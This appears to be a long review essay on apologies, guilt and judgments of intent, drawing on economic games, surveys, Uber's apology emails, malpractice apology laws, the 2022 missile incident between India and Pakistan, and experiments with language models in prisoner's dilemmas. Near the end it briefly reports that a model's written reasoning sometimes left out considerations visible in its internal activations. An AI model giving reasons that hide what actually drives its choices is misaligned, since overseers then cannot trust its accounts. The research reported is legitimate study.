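Participants could answer about 85 per cent of the questions. After the first player had cooperated, 68 per cent of second players answered correctly if they could be punished, and 42 per cent if they couldn't. Suppose that everyone who tried had an 85 per cent chance of success. Then 80 per cent must have tried in the first case and only 49 per cent in the second, which gives these estimates:

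| Out of 100 second players | Punishment possible | No punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 32 | 58 |
| Of these, honest mistakes | 12 | 7 |
| Honest mistakes as a share of offences | 38% | 13% |
| Offenders who apologised | 41% | 9% |

In both cases, the share of offenders who apologised is close to the estimated share who had made honest mistakes. Apologies may have become rare without punishment mainly because far more people were failing on purpose and had no mistake to apologise for. The estimate is rough, and the totals don't show which offenders apologised, so some honest players may have kept quiet while some cheats apologised. Fear probably played a part, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of honesty.

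Even if most apologies were honest, a selfish player could profit from a false one. A deliberately wrong answer saved him 40 points. If he apologised, he had a 48 per cent chance of being punished. Victims who punished in the game without a quiz took between 50 and 65 points on average. If the loss in the quiz game was about 60 points, his expected loss was 29, which left him 11 points ahead. Fischbacher and Utikal likewise find that failing on purpose and apologising was the most profitable strategy.

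The victim met a new partner each round, so she had no record to judge him by and had to rely on his words alone. This made him harder to judge than the offenders most victims face.

### When defectors feel guilty

Anticipated guilt may keep people honest even when no one can catch them. To find out when defectors feel it, Miettinen and Suetens (2008), in *Communication and Guilt in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, had 140 students at Jena play a single round for money. Two cooperators got €10 each and two defectors €6 each, while a player who defected against a cooperator got €16 and left the other with €4. Before playing, each could send a message proposing that both cooperate, and if both sent it, the researchers counted this as an agreement. Players rated their guilt from 0 to 6 after choosing, and again after learning what the partner had done. The middle ratings among defectors were:

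| | Partner's choice unknown | Partner also defected | Partner had cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an agreement | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The median guilt rating among cooperators was 0 throughout. Defectors who had broken an agreement felt some guilt, but it disappeared when they learned that their partner had broken it too. Their intention had not changed, but they now knew what they had done to the other person. This fits Adam Smith's observation that a bad intention troubles us less if it does no harm. A partner's lack of remorse therefore isn't good evidence about his intentions. In a feud, each player may sincerely feel no guilt because the other has been defecting as well.

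Players who had broken their word and taken €6 from someone who kept theirs felt mild guilt, at 2 points out of 6. This may understate how much guilt affects people in general. Of the 102 players with an agreement, 42 defected, and Miettinen and Suetens point out that players who expect to feel guilty may cooperate to avoid it. The defectors would then be the players who mind least.

In some sessions, a player who defected against a cooperator automatically had to transfer 20 cents or €1 to the victim. Cooperation barely changed, but these defectors felt less guilty, even though the transfer was far smaller than the €6 the victim had lost. Compulsory compensation may therefore reduce remorse, perhaps because people feel that even a small forced payment makes up for what they did. The experiment doesn't show whether voluntary compensation would have the same effect.

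### Apologies and renewed trust

An apology for a deliberate act may be more useful if the two people will meet again. Schniter, Sheremeta and Sznycer (2013) studied this with a trust game in *Building and rebuilding trust with promises and apologies*. The investor could keep $5, which left the other player, the trustee, with nothing. Or she could invest it, which gave the trustee $20 to divide as he liked. Before she chose, the trustee made a non-binding promise to return a certain amount. Of 229 investors, 191 invested, and 36 of their trustees returned less than they had promised. The researchers then announced an unexpected second game with the same partner. Before it began, the trustee could write the investor a message and then make a new promise.

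Trustees chose how much to return, so investors had no reason to think a broken promise was an accident, and an apology could only express regret or plans. Schniter and Sheremeta (2014), in *Predictable and Predictive Emotions*, report that apologies were still associated with renewed trust. After controlling for the investor's emotions, the size of the breach and the new promise, the odds that an investor would invest again were about 14 times as high if the trustee had apologised. The true figure could be anywhere from slightly above 1 to more than 100, because so few trustees had anything to apologise for. Sending any message at all multiplied the odds by about 7, so part of the effect may come from making contact.

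After the first game, the trustees had rated how guilty they felt on a five-point scale. Each extra point of guilt multiplied the odds of an apology by about 3.6, even when Schniter and Sheremeta controlled for how far the trustee had fallen short of his promise. Apologies were therefore not only a calculated way to get another investment, and an investor who received one had some reason to think the trustee felt bad.

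The investor had much less reason to think that the trustee would now keep his word. Among the 36 promise-breakers, those who felt guiltier fell short of their second promise by slightly less, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The size of the first breach predicted the second shortfall far better than guilt did. For each extra dollar a trustee fell short of his first promise, he fell short of the second by about 75 cents more. A sample of 36 is too small to show that guilt has no effect, and Miettinen and Suetens cite an experiment by Ketelaar and Au (2003) in which people who felt guilty after defecting cooperated more in later rounds.

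These trustees chose whether to apologise, so the ones who did may have differed from the others in ways that investors noticed. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and Lies*, avoided this problem by controlling the partner's behaviour. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, each participant could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The partner, who was working for the researchers, returned nothing at first but later began to return money. Some participants also received an apology, a promise to change, or both.

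In that experiment, an apology without a promise did little to restore trust, while a promise to change sped up the recovery. Trust recovered once the partner had behaved well for several rounds, but if he had also lied to the participant earlier, it did not fully recover, even after an apology, a promise or a long run of good conduct. Tomlinson (2012), in *The impact of apologies and promises on post‐violation trust*, also separated apologies from promises in a trust game and found that an apology's effect depended on whether a promise came with it.

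A victim deciding whether to trust someone again needs to know what that person will do next, and a promise addresses that directly. This may be why apologies for deliberate acts help somewhat in the trust games but not in Fischbacher and Utikal's game without a quiz, where victims had no next round with the same person and the message could convey only regret. The difference could also arise because Fischbacher and Utikal measured punishment, while the trust games measured whether the victim would risk money again, and people judge these two decisions differently even when nobody apologises.

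Whether an offender should admit fault also depends on the offence. An experiment by Kim and colleagues (2004), described in *Promises and Lies*, found that an apology works better than a denial when the offence looks like incompetence, but that a denial works better when it looks like dishonesty. This fits Ho's theory, in which admitting a mistake damages a person's reputation for competence but improves his reputation for caring. Someone who admits dishonesty harms the reputation that matters most to his victim. But a denial can help only if the victim isn't sure what he did. *When talk is not cheap* (Bottom, Gibson and colleagues, 2002) found that acknowledging a breach worked better than denying it in short interactions. The experiment used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where partners see each other's moves, so a player who denies having defected is unlikely to convince anyone.

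### What a sacrifice adds

In theory, an apology becomes believable when it requires a sacrifice that only a sincere offender would find worthwhile. Fischbacher and Utikal found no sign that a price made apologies more credible. An apology lowered the chance of punishment by 21 percentage points when offenders had to pay 5 points to send it and by 17 when messages were free, but the difference was not reliable. The price did deter some people from apologising. They also report that in Ho's experiment, a repeated trust game, the price of an apology made no difference to how much the victim entrusted in the next round.

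This is about what the theory predicts when an apology between strangers costs 5 points. If punishers took about 60 points, a drop of 17 percentage points in the chance of punishment was worth roughly 10 points to the offender. Neither a cheat nor someone who had failed honestly would meet the victim again, so the drop was worth the same to both, and the price could not distinguish the two.

The psychologist Yohsuke Ohtsubo and his colleagues have tested larger sacrifices, mostly by asking people to imagine them. In the scenarios in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?* (Ohtsubo and Watanabe, 2009), an offender might pay compensation or cancel important plans to apologise. When readers could not tell whether the offender had known he was doing harm, a costly apology seemed more sincere than a plain one and made them more forgiving. In a preliminary study where the offender clearly hadn't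 known, readers still found the costly apology more sincere but forgave him equally either way. This suggested that a sacrifice mainly helps by clearing up doubts about intent.

Ohtsubo and Higuchi (2022) studied apologies with 790 employed people in Japan, each of whom read four scenarios. In one, a friend sends a stream of text messages while the reader is at work, and the reader's boss shouts at them for replying. Some readers learned that the friend didn't know they were working that day, others learned that the friend knew but put their own business first, and the rest weren't told whether the friend knew. The friend then either apologised the next time they met or travelled more than two hours that night to apologise.

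Participants rated how sincere the apology was and how willing they were to forgive. The table shows the correlation of each rating with the sacrifice, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one:

| What the friend knew | Sacrifice and sincerity | Sacrifice and forgiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the reader was at work | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Unclear | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Knew and carried on | 0.43 | 0.27 |

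The earlier result did not replicate. A sacrifice made readers more forgiving regardless of what the friend had known, and the differences among the three forgiveness figures are small enough that they could be due to chance. Ohtsubo and Higuchi suspect that the earlier study missed a small effect, or that readers were already so forgiving of an accident that a sacrifice could add little.

The top row of the table is the most informative. Those readers already knew that the harm was unintended, so the two-hour journey can't have affected their view of intent. The journey also did nothing to undo the harm, so it wasn't compensation. Readers still thought that a friend who made it valued the relationship more and was less likely to cause the same trouble again. A sacrifice therefore seems to work by changing the victim's view of the offender's regret and future conduct.

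Readers still rated the same words and the same journey as least sincere when the friend had knowingly caused the trouble, and as most sincere when the friend hadn't known. People apparently take the offence into account when they judge an apology. Ohtsubo and Higuchi suggest that victims may demand more proof of sincerity after a deliberate offence. They also cite an experiment by Desmet and colleagues (2011), in which paying the victim more than she had lost did less to restore trust when the offence was clearly deliberate.

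A sacrifice also affected perceived sincerity more than forgiveness in every row. Ohtsubo and Higuchi report that Ohtsubo, Watanabe and colleagues found the same pattern in *Are costly apologies universally perceived as being sincere?*, when they put such scenarios to people in seven countries, including Chile, Indonesia and the Netherlands. A victim can believe that someone is sorry and still not forgive him, perhaps because the harm was too great or because she doesn't trust him to do better.

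Bottom and his colleagues studied repeated games in which, after a breach, the offender offered an explanation or an apology, or gave up something to make amends. *When talk is not cheap* reports that players could rebuild cooperation, and that words alone helped somewhat but amends helped more. Amends also repay some of the victim's loss, so this comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from the offender's sacrifice and how much from the victim's gain. An experimenter could separate the two by having some offenders destroy the same number of points that others hand over.

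### Imagined apologies

Scenario studies depend on people knowing how they would react. De Cremer, Pillutla and Reinders Folmer (2011), in *How Important Is an Apology to You?*, found that people overestimate how much an apology will affect them. Participants gave €10 to a partner, the researchers tripled it, and the partner returned only €5. Some participants then received an apology and others imagined receiving one. Those who imagined the apology valued it more than those who received it. People also overestimated how much an apology would restore their trust.

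The scenarios may therefore exaggerate how much good an apology does. The comparison between a costly and a plain apology is safer, because Ohtsubo and Higuchi's participants imagined both kinds, so a general exaggeration would raise both ratings. The comparison would still mislead if people exaggerate the effect of a costly apology more than that of a plain one. The laboratory experiments with real money found no benefit from making an apology costly, but the cost was five cents. Apart from the amends in the repeated game, nobody in these studies received a real apology that had required a large sacrifice.

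### Blushes and regretful faces

An apology in words is easy to fake, but an involuntary sign of remorse should be harder. Frank's argument that guilt is an honest signal depends on victims seeing it and responding to it. Experimenters can test whether victims respond by showing people a partner's face after a defection.

De Melo, Carnevale and colleagues (2014), in *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, had people play a repeated game against a partner with a computer-generated face. They found that a smile after both players had cooperated encouraged people to cooperate, while a smile from a competitive partner made them more wary. People seemed to infer from the emotion what the partner wanted and whom he blamed for the result, and then to predict his next move. On this account, a partner who looks regretful after exploiting someone shows that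 he dislikes the outcome and blames himself, so he is likely to cooperate next time.

That is an inference about goals and future conduct more than about whether the last move was an accident. Someone who meant to defect and regrets it looks the same as someone whose move went wrong. The expression could also have been deceptive, because the researchers chose the faces and could have paired a regretful one with any strategy. The study therefore shows what people infer from an expression, but it can't show whether real partners who look sorry cooperate more.

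A blush is a better candidate for an honest sign, because hardly anyone can blush at will. In *Saved by the Blush* (Dijk, Koenig and colleagues, 2011), participants played a prisoner's dilemma against a virtual opponent who defected in the second round, then saw a photograph of her, either blushing or not. They entrusted more money to the blushing opponent in a later game, judged her more favourably and thought her less likely to defect again. Participants already knew she had defected, as with an apology after a broken promise, so the blush mainly affected what they expected of her.

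A blush can count against a player when her partner doesn't yet know whether she did anything wrong. In *Blushing May Signify Guilt*, de Jong, Peters and De Cremer (2003) found that observers of ambiguous incidents could take a blush as a sign of guilt. A player who defects by accident may blush from embarrassment and so persuade her partner that she meant to do it. If he already knows she meant to, the same blush may persuade him that she won't do it again.

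## Surveys and real disputes: who is believed

A suspicious victim is more likely to see ill will in a blush, an excuse or a defection with no explanation. Psychologists have measured how much people differ in suspicion by describing the same harm to many people and asking what whoever caused it intended.

### Children who expect hostility

Dodge, Malone and colleagues (2015), in *Hostile Attributional Bias and Aggressive Behavior in Global Context*, followed 1,299 children from 12 communities in nine countries. When the children were about ten, the researchers asked them to imagine ten incidents. In one, they are walking to school in new shoes when another child bumps them from behind into a puddle. Each child said whether the other child had done it by accident or on purpose, and chose how to respond.

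The children saw hostile intent in 38.5 per cent of the incidents. They chose an aggressive response 19.6 per cent of the time when they saw hostile intent, and 3.7 per cent of the time when they thought it was an accident. More than three quarters of the aggressive choices therefore came after a child saw hostile intent, although four in five judgements of hostile intent led to no aggression. The gap between the two rates may reflect which children are aggressive more than what provokes each of them. Based on these percentages, the odds of aggression were about 6 times as high when children saw hostile intent, but when Dodge and colleagues compared each child's answers with the same child's other answers, they were only 1.46 times as high.

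Children who often assumed hostility later rated themselves as more aggressive, even after the researchers allowed for earlier aggression. Their mothers' ratings showed no clear change. Aggression also seems to lead children to assume hostility, since aggressive children became more likely to do so a year later. Dodge and colleagues suggest that an aggressive child provokes others into aggression and so learns to expect it.

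Psychologists call this habit hostile attributional bias, but it may not always be a mistake. The imagined incidents had no right answer, and a child whose schoolmates often push him on purpose has good reason to suspect that the next push is deliberate too. According to the East Idaho News report *Expectation of hostility kicks kids into aggressive mode, study says*, the communities most inclined to assume hostility included Zarqa in Jordan and Naples in Italy, and those least inclined included Trollhättan in Sweden and Jinan in China. Dodge and colleagues think these differences may stem from real threats and poverty, which parents prepare their children to face. One exception to the pattern was Manila, where children were among the least likely to assume hostility, yet they and their mothers reported relatively high levels of aggression.

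A tit-for-tat player hits back after every defection, whatever the partner meant by it. Yet Dodge and colleagues say that tit-for-tat players interpret ambiguous acts as benign, and contrast this with assuming hostility and hitting back.

Later research confirms the link between hostile readings and aggression but finds it modest. *Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited* (Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues, 2019) combined 111 studies with 29,272 participants and found an average effect of 0.33 standard deviations, so a typical aggressive child assumes hostility more often than about 63 per cent of other children. The effect varied widely between studies. It was twice as large among aggressive children whom their peers had also rejected (0.61) as among aggressive children in general (0.30), but hardly depended on whether the other child was a stranger, a friend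 or an enemy.

The effect was much larger, at 1.33, when a real child provoked the participant in person. Verhoef and colleagues conclude that emotional involvement strengthens the link, but this figure comes from two studies with 57 children in total. The other results don't fully fit this conclusion, since stories children read for themselves produced a larger effect (0.44) than videos (0.23).

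If hostile readings cause aggression, teaching people to make kinder ones should reduce it. Dodge and colleagues cite school programmes that seem to have done so. But AlMoghrabi, Verhoef and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Cognitive Bias Modification on Hostile Interpretation Bias*, reviewed training to change such readings and found that it reduced only self-reported aggression. The effect on other measures of aggression was zero once they left out one study with an exceptionally large result. People who have just had this training can probably guess what answers the researchers hope for. A small study of 67 people by Puzzo, Hamid‐Saifullah and colleagues (2026), *The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases*, also linked hostile interpretations to self-reported aggression, while aggressive behaviour under provocation in the laboratory was associated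 with attention to angry faces.

### Greed or spite

A player who keeps all the money may want more for himself or want the other player to have nothing. In *Paranoia and the social representation of others*, Raihani and Bell (2017) asked people to rate these explanations in a dictator game, where one player, the dictator, either splits 50 cents equally or keeps it all, and the other must accept the result. The 1,274 receivers and 1,123 observers rated, from 1 to 100, how far a wish to earn more explained the dictator's choice, and how far a wish to reduce the other player's earnings did. Self-interest averaged 72.5 and harmful intent 20.5.

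At least five days earlier, the participants had completed a questionnaire on paranoid thoughts, such as the belief that other people mean them harm. The more paranoid they were, the more harmful intent they saw, even in dictators who had split the money equally. These are the factors by which each difference multiplied the odds of a higher rating for harmful intent, calculated from Raihani and Bell's estimates:

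| Difference | Factor |
|---|---|
| A judge two standard deviations more paranoid | 2.3 |
| The dictator took money from the receiver instead of withholding it | 2.2 |
| The dictator left the receiver with nothing instead of half | 1.8 |

The second row concerns only how the money changed hands, because the final sums were the same. A large difference in paranoia therefore affected the judgment at least as much as what the dictator had done. Paranoid observers saw as much harmful intent as paranoid receivers did, which Raihani and Bell take as a sign that paranoia involves a low opinion of people in general and not only fear for oneself. Nobody can check the ratings against the truth, because the dictator's choice was the only evidence of his motive.

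In a single round, a player has little besides her prior opinion by which to judge a partner. Barnby, Deeley and colleagues (2020), in *Paranoia, sensitization and social inference*, gave British participants more evidence by having them play six rounds with each of three partners, with 10 pence at stake per round. One partner always took half, one always took everything, and one did either with equal probability. The two studies had 812 and 885 players, who rated their partner's motives after every round.

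More paranoid players again saw more harmful intent in all three partners, and they reached a high rating sooner. They did not see more self-interest, so paranoia did not simply make them cynical about everything. Over six rounds with the fair partner, their ratings of harmful intent fell further than other players' did, though from a higher starting point. With the unfair partner, their ratings stayed high. A suspicious player may come to trust a partner who keeps cooperating, if her early suspicions don't end the relationship first.

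Players who met the unfair partner first saw less harmful intent in him than players who had already met a fair one, probably because the fair partner had shown them that a partner could behave better. Anxious and worried players did not see more harmful intent, although Barnby and colleagues had expected them to. When the players later became dictators, the more paranoid ones were less fair to a new partner, and so were those who had attributed other people's choices to self-interest.

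These participants reported no history of mental illness, and Barnby and colleagues are unsure how closely the highest scorers resemble patients with paranoid delusions. The games measure suspicion but not retaliation, because the receiver in a dictator game cannot respond.

People may also suspect groups more than individuals. In *Paranoia and conspiracy*, players in a trust game saw more harmful intent in a pair of opponents who seemed cohesive than in a pair who did not. More paranoid players saw more harmful intent in both kinds of pair, but cohesion affected them no more than it affected other players. A cohesive pair can coordinate, so it is harder to dismiss an unfair outcome as one person's lapse.

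### When intention matters less

Two people may agree that a harm was accidental and still disagree about how much that excuses it. In *Small-Scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment*, Barrett and colleagues (2016) presented stories of wrongdoing to about 320 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and two were Western, in Los Angeles and a Ukrainian village. In one story, a man takes someone else's bag, either on purpose or because he thinks it is his own.

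People in every society studied took some account of intentions and mitigating circumstances, but how much varied greatly. Intention mattered most in the two Western societies and made little difference on Yasawa, an island in Fiji, where people traditionally avoid speculating about what is in others' minds. The weight given to intention also depended on the offence. Some groups judged poisoning a shared water supply by accident to be about as bad as doing it on purpose. In the dice experiments, students at American universities varied a good deal in how much attention they paid to intention, but the variation worldwide is probably greater.

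In *Kinship Intensity and the Use of Mental States in Moral Judgment across Societies*, Curtin and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation based on family structure. They argue that judging others by their intentions is less useful where people live in tight networks of relatives. Intentions help predict who is likely to behave well in future, which matters more to someone who can choose among many partners than to someone bound to the same kin for life. The argument fits the finding that people pay more attention to intention when deciding whether to leave a partner than when deciding whether to punish one.

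Across the same ten societies, Curtin and colleagues found that people relied less on intentions where kinship was more intensive. They also found in anthropological records that holding people liable for harm regardless of intent had been common around the world. Ten societies is a small sample, and those with intensive kinship also differ from Los Angeles in wealth, schooling and law. Participants responded to imaginary stories, so their answers show how they judge an offence but not what they would do to the offender.

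People within one society differ too. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Van Houwelingen, Van Dijke and colleagues (2022) argue that intention matters most to people who see being moral as central to who they are. They had 112 Dutch students each invest €10 in a supposed subordinate, which gave him €30 to divide. He returned only €5. Some students read a message from him saying he hadn't really understood the rules, and learned that he had answered only one comprehension question correctly. Others learned that he had understood everything. The students could then take back up to €25.

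As the researchers had predicted, intention affected punishment mainly among students who had done a writing exercise that reminded them of their moral values. Students only partly believed the confused subordinate's excuse, even though evidence supported it. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated his behaviour 4.27 for intentionality, slightly above the midpoint, against 5.28 for the subordinate who had understood.

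Van Houwelingen and colleagues then asked managers to recall either an intentional or an unintentional offence by a subordinate. The managers reported punishing intentional offences more and forgiving unintentional ones more, again mainly if they considered morality central to themselves. The offences and their consequences were real, but the study relied on the managers' accounts of which were deliberate. Forgiving someone may also lead a manager to remember the offence as an accident.

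### Apologising for a late ride

Data on what people do after a harm don't rely on their memory. Raihani and Bshary point out that outside the laboratory, people who could punish an offender often withhold help or take their business elsewhere instead. A company can measure lost business directly from what its customers spend.

Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, ran an experiment on 1.5 million Uber customers in six large American markets in 2017. Ho is the Benjamin Ho whose theory treats apologies as signals, and his three co-authors worked for Uber when they did the research. The team first compared riders who had a very late trip with similar riders whose trip was on time, and estimated that those with the late trip went on to spend 5 to 10 per cent less.

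Riders entered the experiment when they arrived much later than the app had predicted, usually by more than 10 to 15 minutes. An hour later, depending on the group to which the researchers had assigned them, they received an email or nothing. The basic apology said that the trip had taken too long and that this was not acceptable. Another version admitted that the wrong estimate was Uber's fault, and a third promised that the company was working hard to give reliable arrival times. Half of the groups also got a $5 coupon. These are the estimated changes in spending, after subtracting any discounts, compared with late riders who received nothing:

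| Email | Next 7 days | Next 84 days |
|---|---|---|
| Basic apology | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Admission of fault | +0.6% | −0.6% |
| Promise to improve | −0.2% | −1.4% |
| Coupon without an apology | +1.5% | +0.8% |
| Basic apology and coupon | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| Admission of fault and coupon | +1.3% | +1.1% |
| Promise to improve and coupon | +0.8% | −0.6% |

Changes of less than about one percentage point could easily be due to chance, so words alone had little effect at first. If anything, riders who received only words spent less over the following months. A coupon helped, but even in the first week it recovered less than a third of the estimated loss from a late ride.

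The results from Halperin and colleagues support the claim that money works better than words, which is narrower than their conclusion that an apology needs a real sacrifice to work. The coupon did as well without an apology as with one, so riders may have just liked the discount. To test this, they compared it with a $5 promotion Uber had sent to other riders at random times. The random promotion did worse by about 8 per cent of a week's spending, which suggests the coupon worked partly because it followed a failure. The comparison is imperfect because the two promotions had different terms, but researchers at Via, another ride company, also found that $5 helped after a bad ride and did not help at a random time. Via's apologies without money had no significant effect either.

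Few riders may have noticed the wording, since only about 30 per cent opened the emails. Abeler and colleagues (2010) found the opposite in an experiment on an online auction site, where an apology persuaded more dissatisfied customers to change a bad rating than an offer of money did. Halperin and colleagues suspect that those customers saw the money as a bribe, since the seller offered it in return for a better rating.

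Halperin and colleagues also tested repeated apologies. When a rider had a second or third late trip, the researchers decided at random whether to send another apology. A first apology with a coupon raised spending over the next week by about 2 per cent. A second had no clear effect. Riders who received a third spent less than those who had also had three late trips but received only two apologies. The researchers explain this by treating an apology as a promise that each new delay breaks. They seem to have used the email that promised to improve, so an apology without such a promise might lose its effect more slowly.

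The riders' reactions to different delays are more direct evidence about blame. Apologies worked best after slight or extreme delays and worst after moderate ones. According to Halperin and colleagues, a rider can attribute an extreme delay to weather or traffic, whereas a moderate one looks like the company's fault. But this explanation doesn't follow from their model, which assumes that delays at good and bad companies follow bell curves of equal width and that the bad company's average is higher, so every extra minute is further evidence of a bad company. If the averages are 0 and 5 minutes late, with a standard deviation of 5, a delay of 5 minutes is 1.6 times as likely at the bad company as at the good one, and a delay of 15 minutes is 12 times as likely. Their prediction would follow if a good company were rarely late but sometimes very late.

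Riders made these decisions with their own money and did not know they were in an experiment. But the researchers could observe only their spending, so they could not tell whether someone who stayed had forgiven Uber, believed its excuse or found no convenient alternative.

### Apologies that a court may not hear

Apologising is riskier for doctors than for Uber, because an injured patient may use the apology against them in court. Most American states have laws that keep some apologies out of malpractice trials. Many of these laws protect only expressions of sympathy, so a doctor may safely say she is sorry a patient is in pain but not that she caused the pain by mistake.

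*Does Sorry Work?* (Ho and Liu, 2011) compared changes in malpractice cases between states that passed apology laws and states that did not. After the laws passed, cases were resolved faster and average payments for the most serious injuries fell. The number of resolved cases rose at first, which Ho and Liu attributed to quicker settlements. They expected fewer cases in the long run.

McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, reached a less hopeful conclusion from an insurer's records on 90 per cent of the country's doctors in one specialty. Among doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, apology laws raised both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. Among surgeons, the laws had no substantial effect. One explanation is that surgical errors are often obvious, whereas other patients may first learn of a mistake from an apology.

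Ho and Liu used a federal register of malpractice payments, which leaves out claims that ended without a payment, while the other study used the insurer's records, which included them. Neither study could observe whether doctors apologised, so both measured the effect of a law rather than of an apology. In theory, the laws could even weaken apologies, because a doctor who admits fault at the risk of a lawsuit gives her patient stronger evidence of good faith than one who knows that the court will never hear the admission.

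### A missile lands in Pakistan

When one state harms another, usually no court can compel either to reveal what happened. On 9 March 2022, a missile from India landed near Mian Channu, a town in Pakistan's Punjab province. It damaged property but killed nobody. Both countries have nuclear weapons and had carried out air strikes against each other three years earlier, so Pakistan had little reason to assume goodwill.

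Pakistan's military made the incident public the next day. Its spokesman, Major General Babar Iftikhar, said a supersonic object without a warhead had travelled 124 kilometres through Pakistani airspace, and that it was up to India to explain. On 11 March, India's defence ministry said a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused an accidental firing. It called the incident "deeply regrettable" and announced a high-level inquiry.

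Pakistan's foreign ministry found this explanation too simple. It asked why India had not informed Pakistan at once and whether the armed forces or "rogue elements" had been handling the missile. It also demanded a joint investigation. Prime Minister Imran Khan said Pakistan could have responded but had shown restraint. The American State Department said it had no indication that the launch was anything but an accident.

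In August, the Indian Air Force reported that its inquiry blamed three officers for departing from standard procedures, and that the government had dismissed them. In March, the ministry had attributed the launch to a malfunction. The new explanation doesn't make the launch deliberate, but it describes an accident that more care could have prevented, unlike one in which a computer flips a player's move. Pakistan rejected the findings as inadequate and repeated its demand for a joint investigation.

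Pakistan's reasons for holding back can only be inferred. Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Pakistan had prepared a similar missile for a reply but held back because an early assessment suggested that something was amiss. The physical evidence supported that assessment, since a state that wanted to attack would be unlikely to send a single missile without a warhead to a place of no military importance. If Pakistan had beforehand considered an attack ten times as likely as an accidental launch, and if an accident was a hundred times as likely as an attack to produce this evidence, the odds would have become 10 to 1 in favour of an accident. These numbers are only illustrative, but a victim with a poor opinion of the other side can still reach a charitable conclusion in this way.

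The same evidence is weaker against the possibility that India wanted to test Pakistan's air defences, because a test would also involve a single unarmed missile. Pakistan's restraint does not prove that it believed India, either. The damage was slight and a reprisal could have started a war, so even a government that suspected a test might have chosen not to retaliate. For a similar reason, players in the repeated games often overlooked defections they knew were deliberate.

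India could have done more afterwards to settle whether the launch was an accident. The Saxon in the trenches shouted his apology as soon as he could, whereas India did not explain publicly until two days after the launch, a day after Pakistan had announced it. Dismissing three officers ended their careers but was a small sacrifice for the government, which could have done the same to hide a deliberate launch. A joint investigation would have been better evidence, because a guilty government would have had much more to fear from it. India's failure to agree to one is weaker evidence of guilt than agreement would have been of innocence, since even an innocent government has reasons to keep a rival's inspectors away from its missiles. The launch was very probably an accident, but only India investigated it.

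## Experiments on language-model agents

Researchers who use language models as players can compare the move a player chose with the move that was carried out and run the same situation again, neither of which outsiders could do with the Indian missile launch. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. The researcher describes a game in a written prompt and asks the model for a move. No information carries over between requests unless the prompt repeats it, so the researcher can invent the previous round, ask for the next move fifty times, then change one sentence and ask fifty times more. The software running the game can reverse some moves at random and keep a record of the moves the model chose.

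The reasons models give for their moves are weaker evidence than the moves themselves. A model can produce a plausible reason for an apology because it has learned from a lot of text in which people explain their apologies. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, compared the reasoning a model wrote before each move with its activations, the numbers it computes internally. The written reasoning sometimes left out considerations, such as fear of exploitation, that they could detect in the activations.

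### GPT-4 and a single defection

The best-known early result comes from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. Changing the order of the options, their labels or the currency made little difference. In the published version, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) report that both players cooperated in at most 10 per cent of rounds under all but two of the variations.

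GPT-4 may have judged its partner correctly and still chosen to defect. Mutual cooperation gave each player 8 points, and defecting against a cooperator gave 10, so nine rounds of defection against this harmless program earned 18 points more than nine rounds of cooperation. The prompt also stated the number of rounds, which removes the usual reason to cooperate. GPT-4 defected in every round even when the researchers told it that its partner would defect once and then always cooperate.

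When the researchers instead told GPT-4 that the other player could sometimes make mistakes, it returned to cooperation in round 3. People in the Harvard experiments were likewise more lenient when defections could be accidental. But GPT-4 gave up 2 points in every round in which it cooperated, because a partner who always cooperates after an initial defection is just as easy to exploit whether or not that defection was a mistake. GPT-4 may have inferred something about the partner's intention, or it may have taken the sentence about mistakes as a hint that it was expected to be lenient. An experimenter could test between these explanations by varying the stated error rate and checking whether GPT-4 forgives more when the rate is higher.

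### Later models

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, used Axelrod's payoffs and described the previous round to each model, asking 50 times for its next move after each possible outcome. The prompt didn't mention errors. All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation. This is how often they cooperated after the other outcomes:

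| Model | Partner had exploited it | It had exploited the partner | Both had defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 54% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 | 26% | 98% | 56% |

(The 0 and 100 for GPT-5 follow from the description of its strategy as lying between two others that share those values.)

Only Llama was ever lenient, and its rate of 26 per cent is below the one third at which generosity starts to reward defectors. Two players who followed Claude's answers exactly would feud after one accident, taking turns to retaliate as two tit-for-tat players do, even though Claude's answers look the most conciliatory. GPT-5's answers would end the feud sooner, because nearly half the time the offender would defect again, producing a round of mutual defection after which both would cooperate.

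Small changes in the prompt's wording altered these strategies a great deal. In the original prompt, the game lasted "several rounds". When Pal and colleagues replaced this with a stated chance that the game would end after each round, Llama stopped forgiving and defected after any defection, even when that chance was only 1 per cent. The original prompt also defined the models' reward as their total points, but adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" still made Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini defect almost always.

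The software running an experiment can also cause accidental defections. In the design described in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the program records a defection if it cannot read a model's reply after one retry, so the partner would respond to a move the model did not choose.

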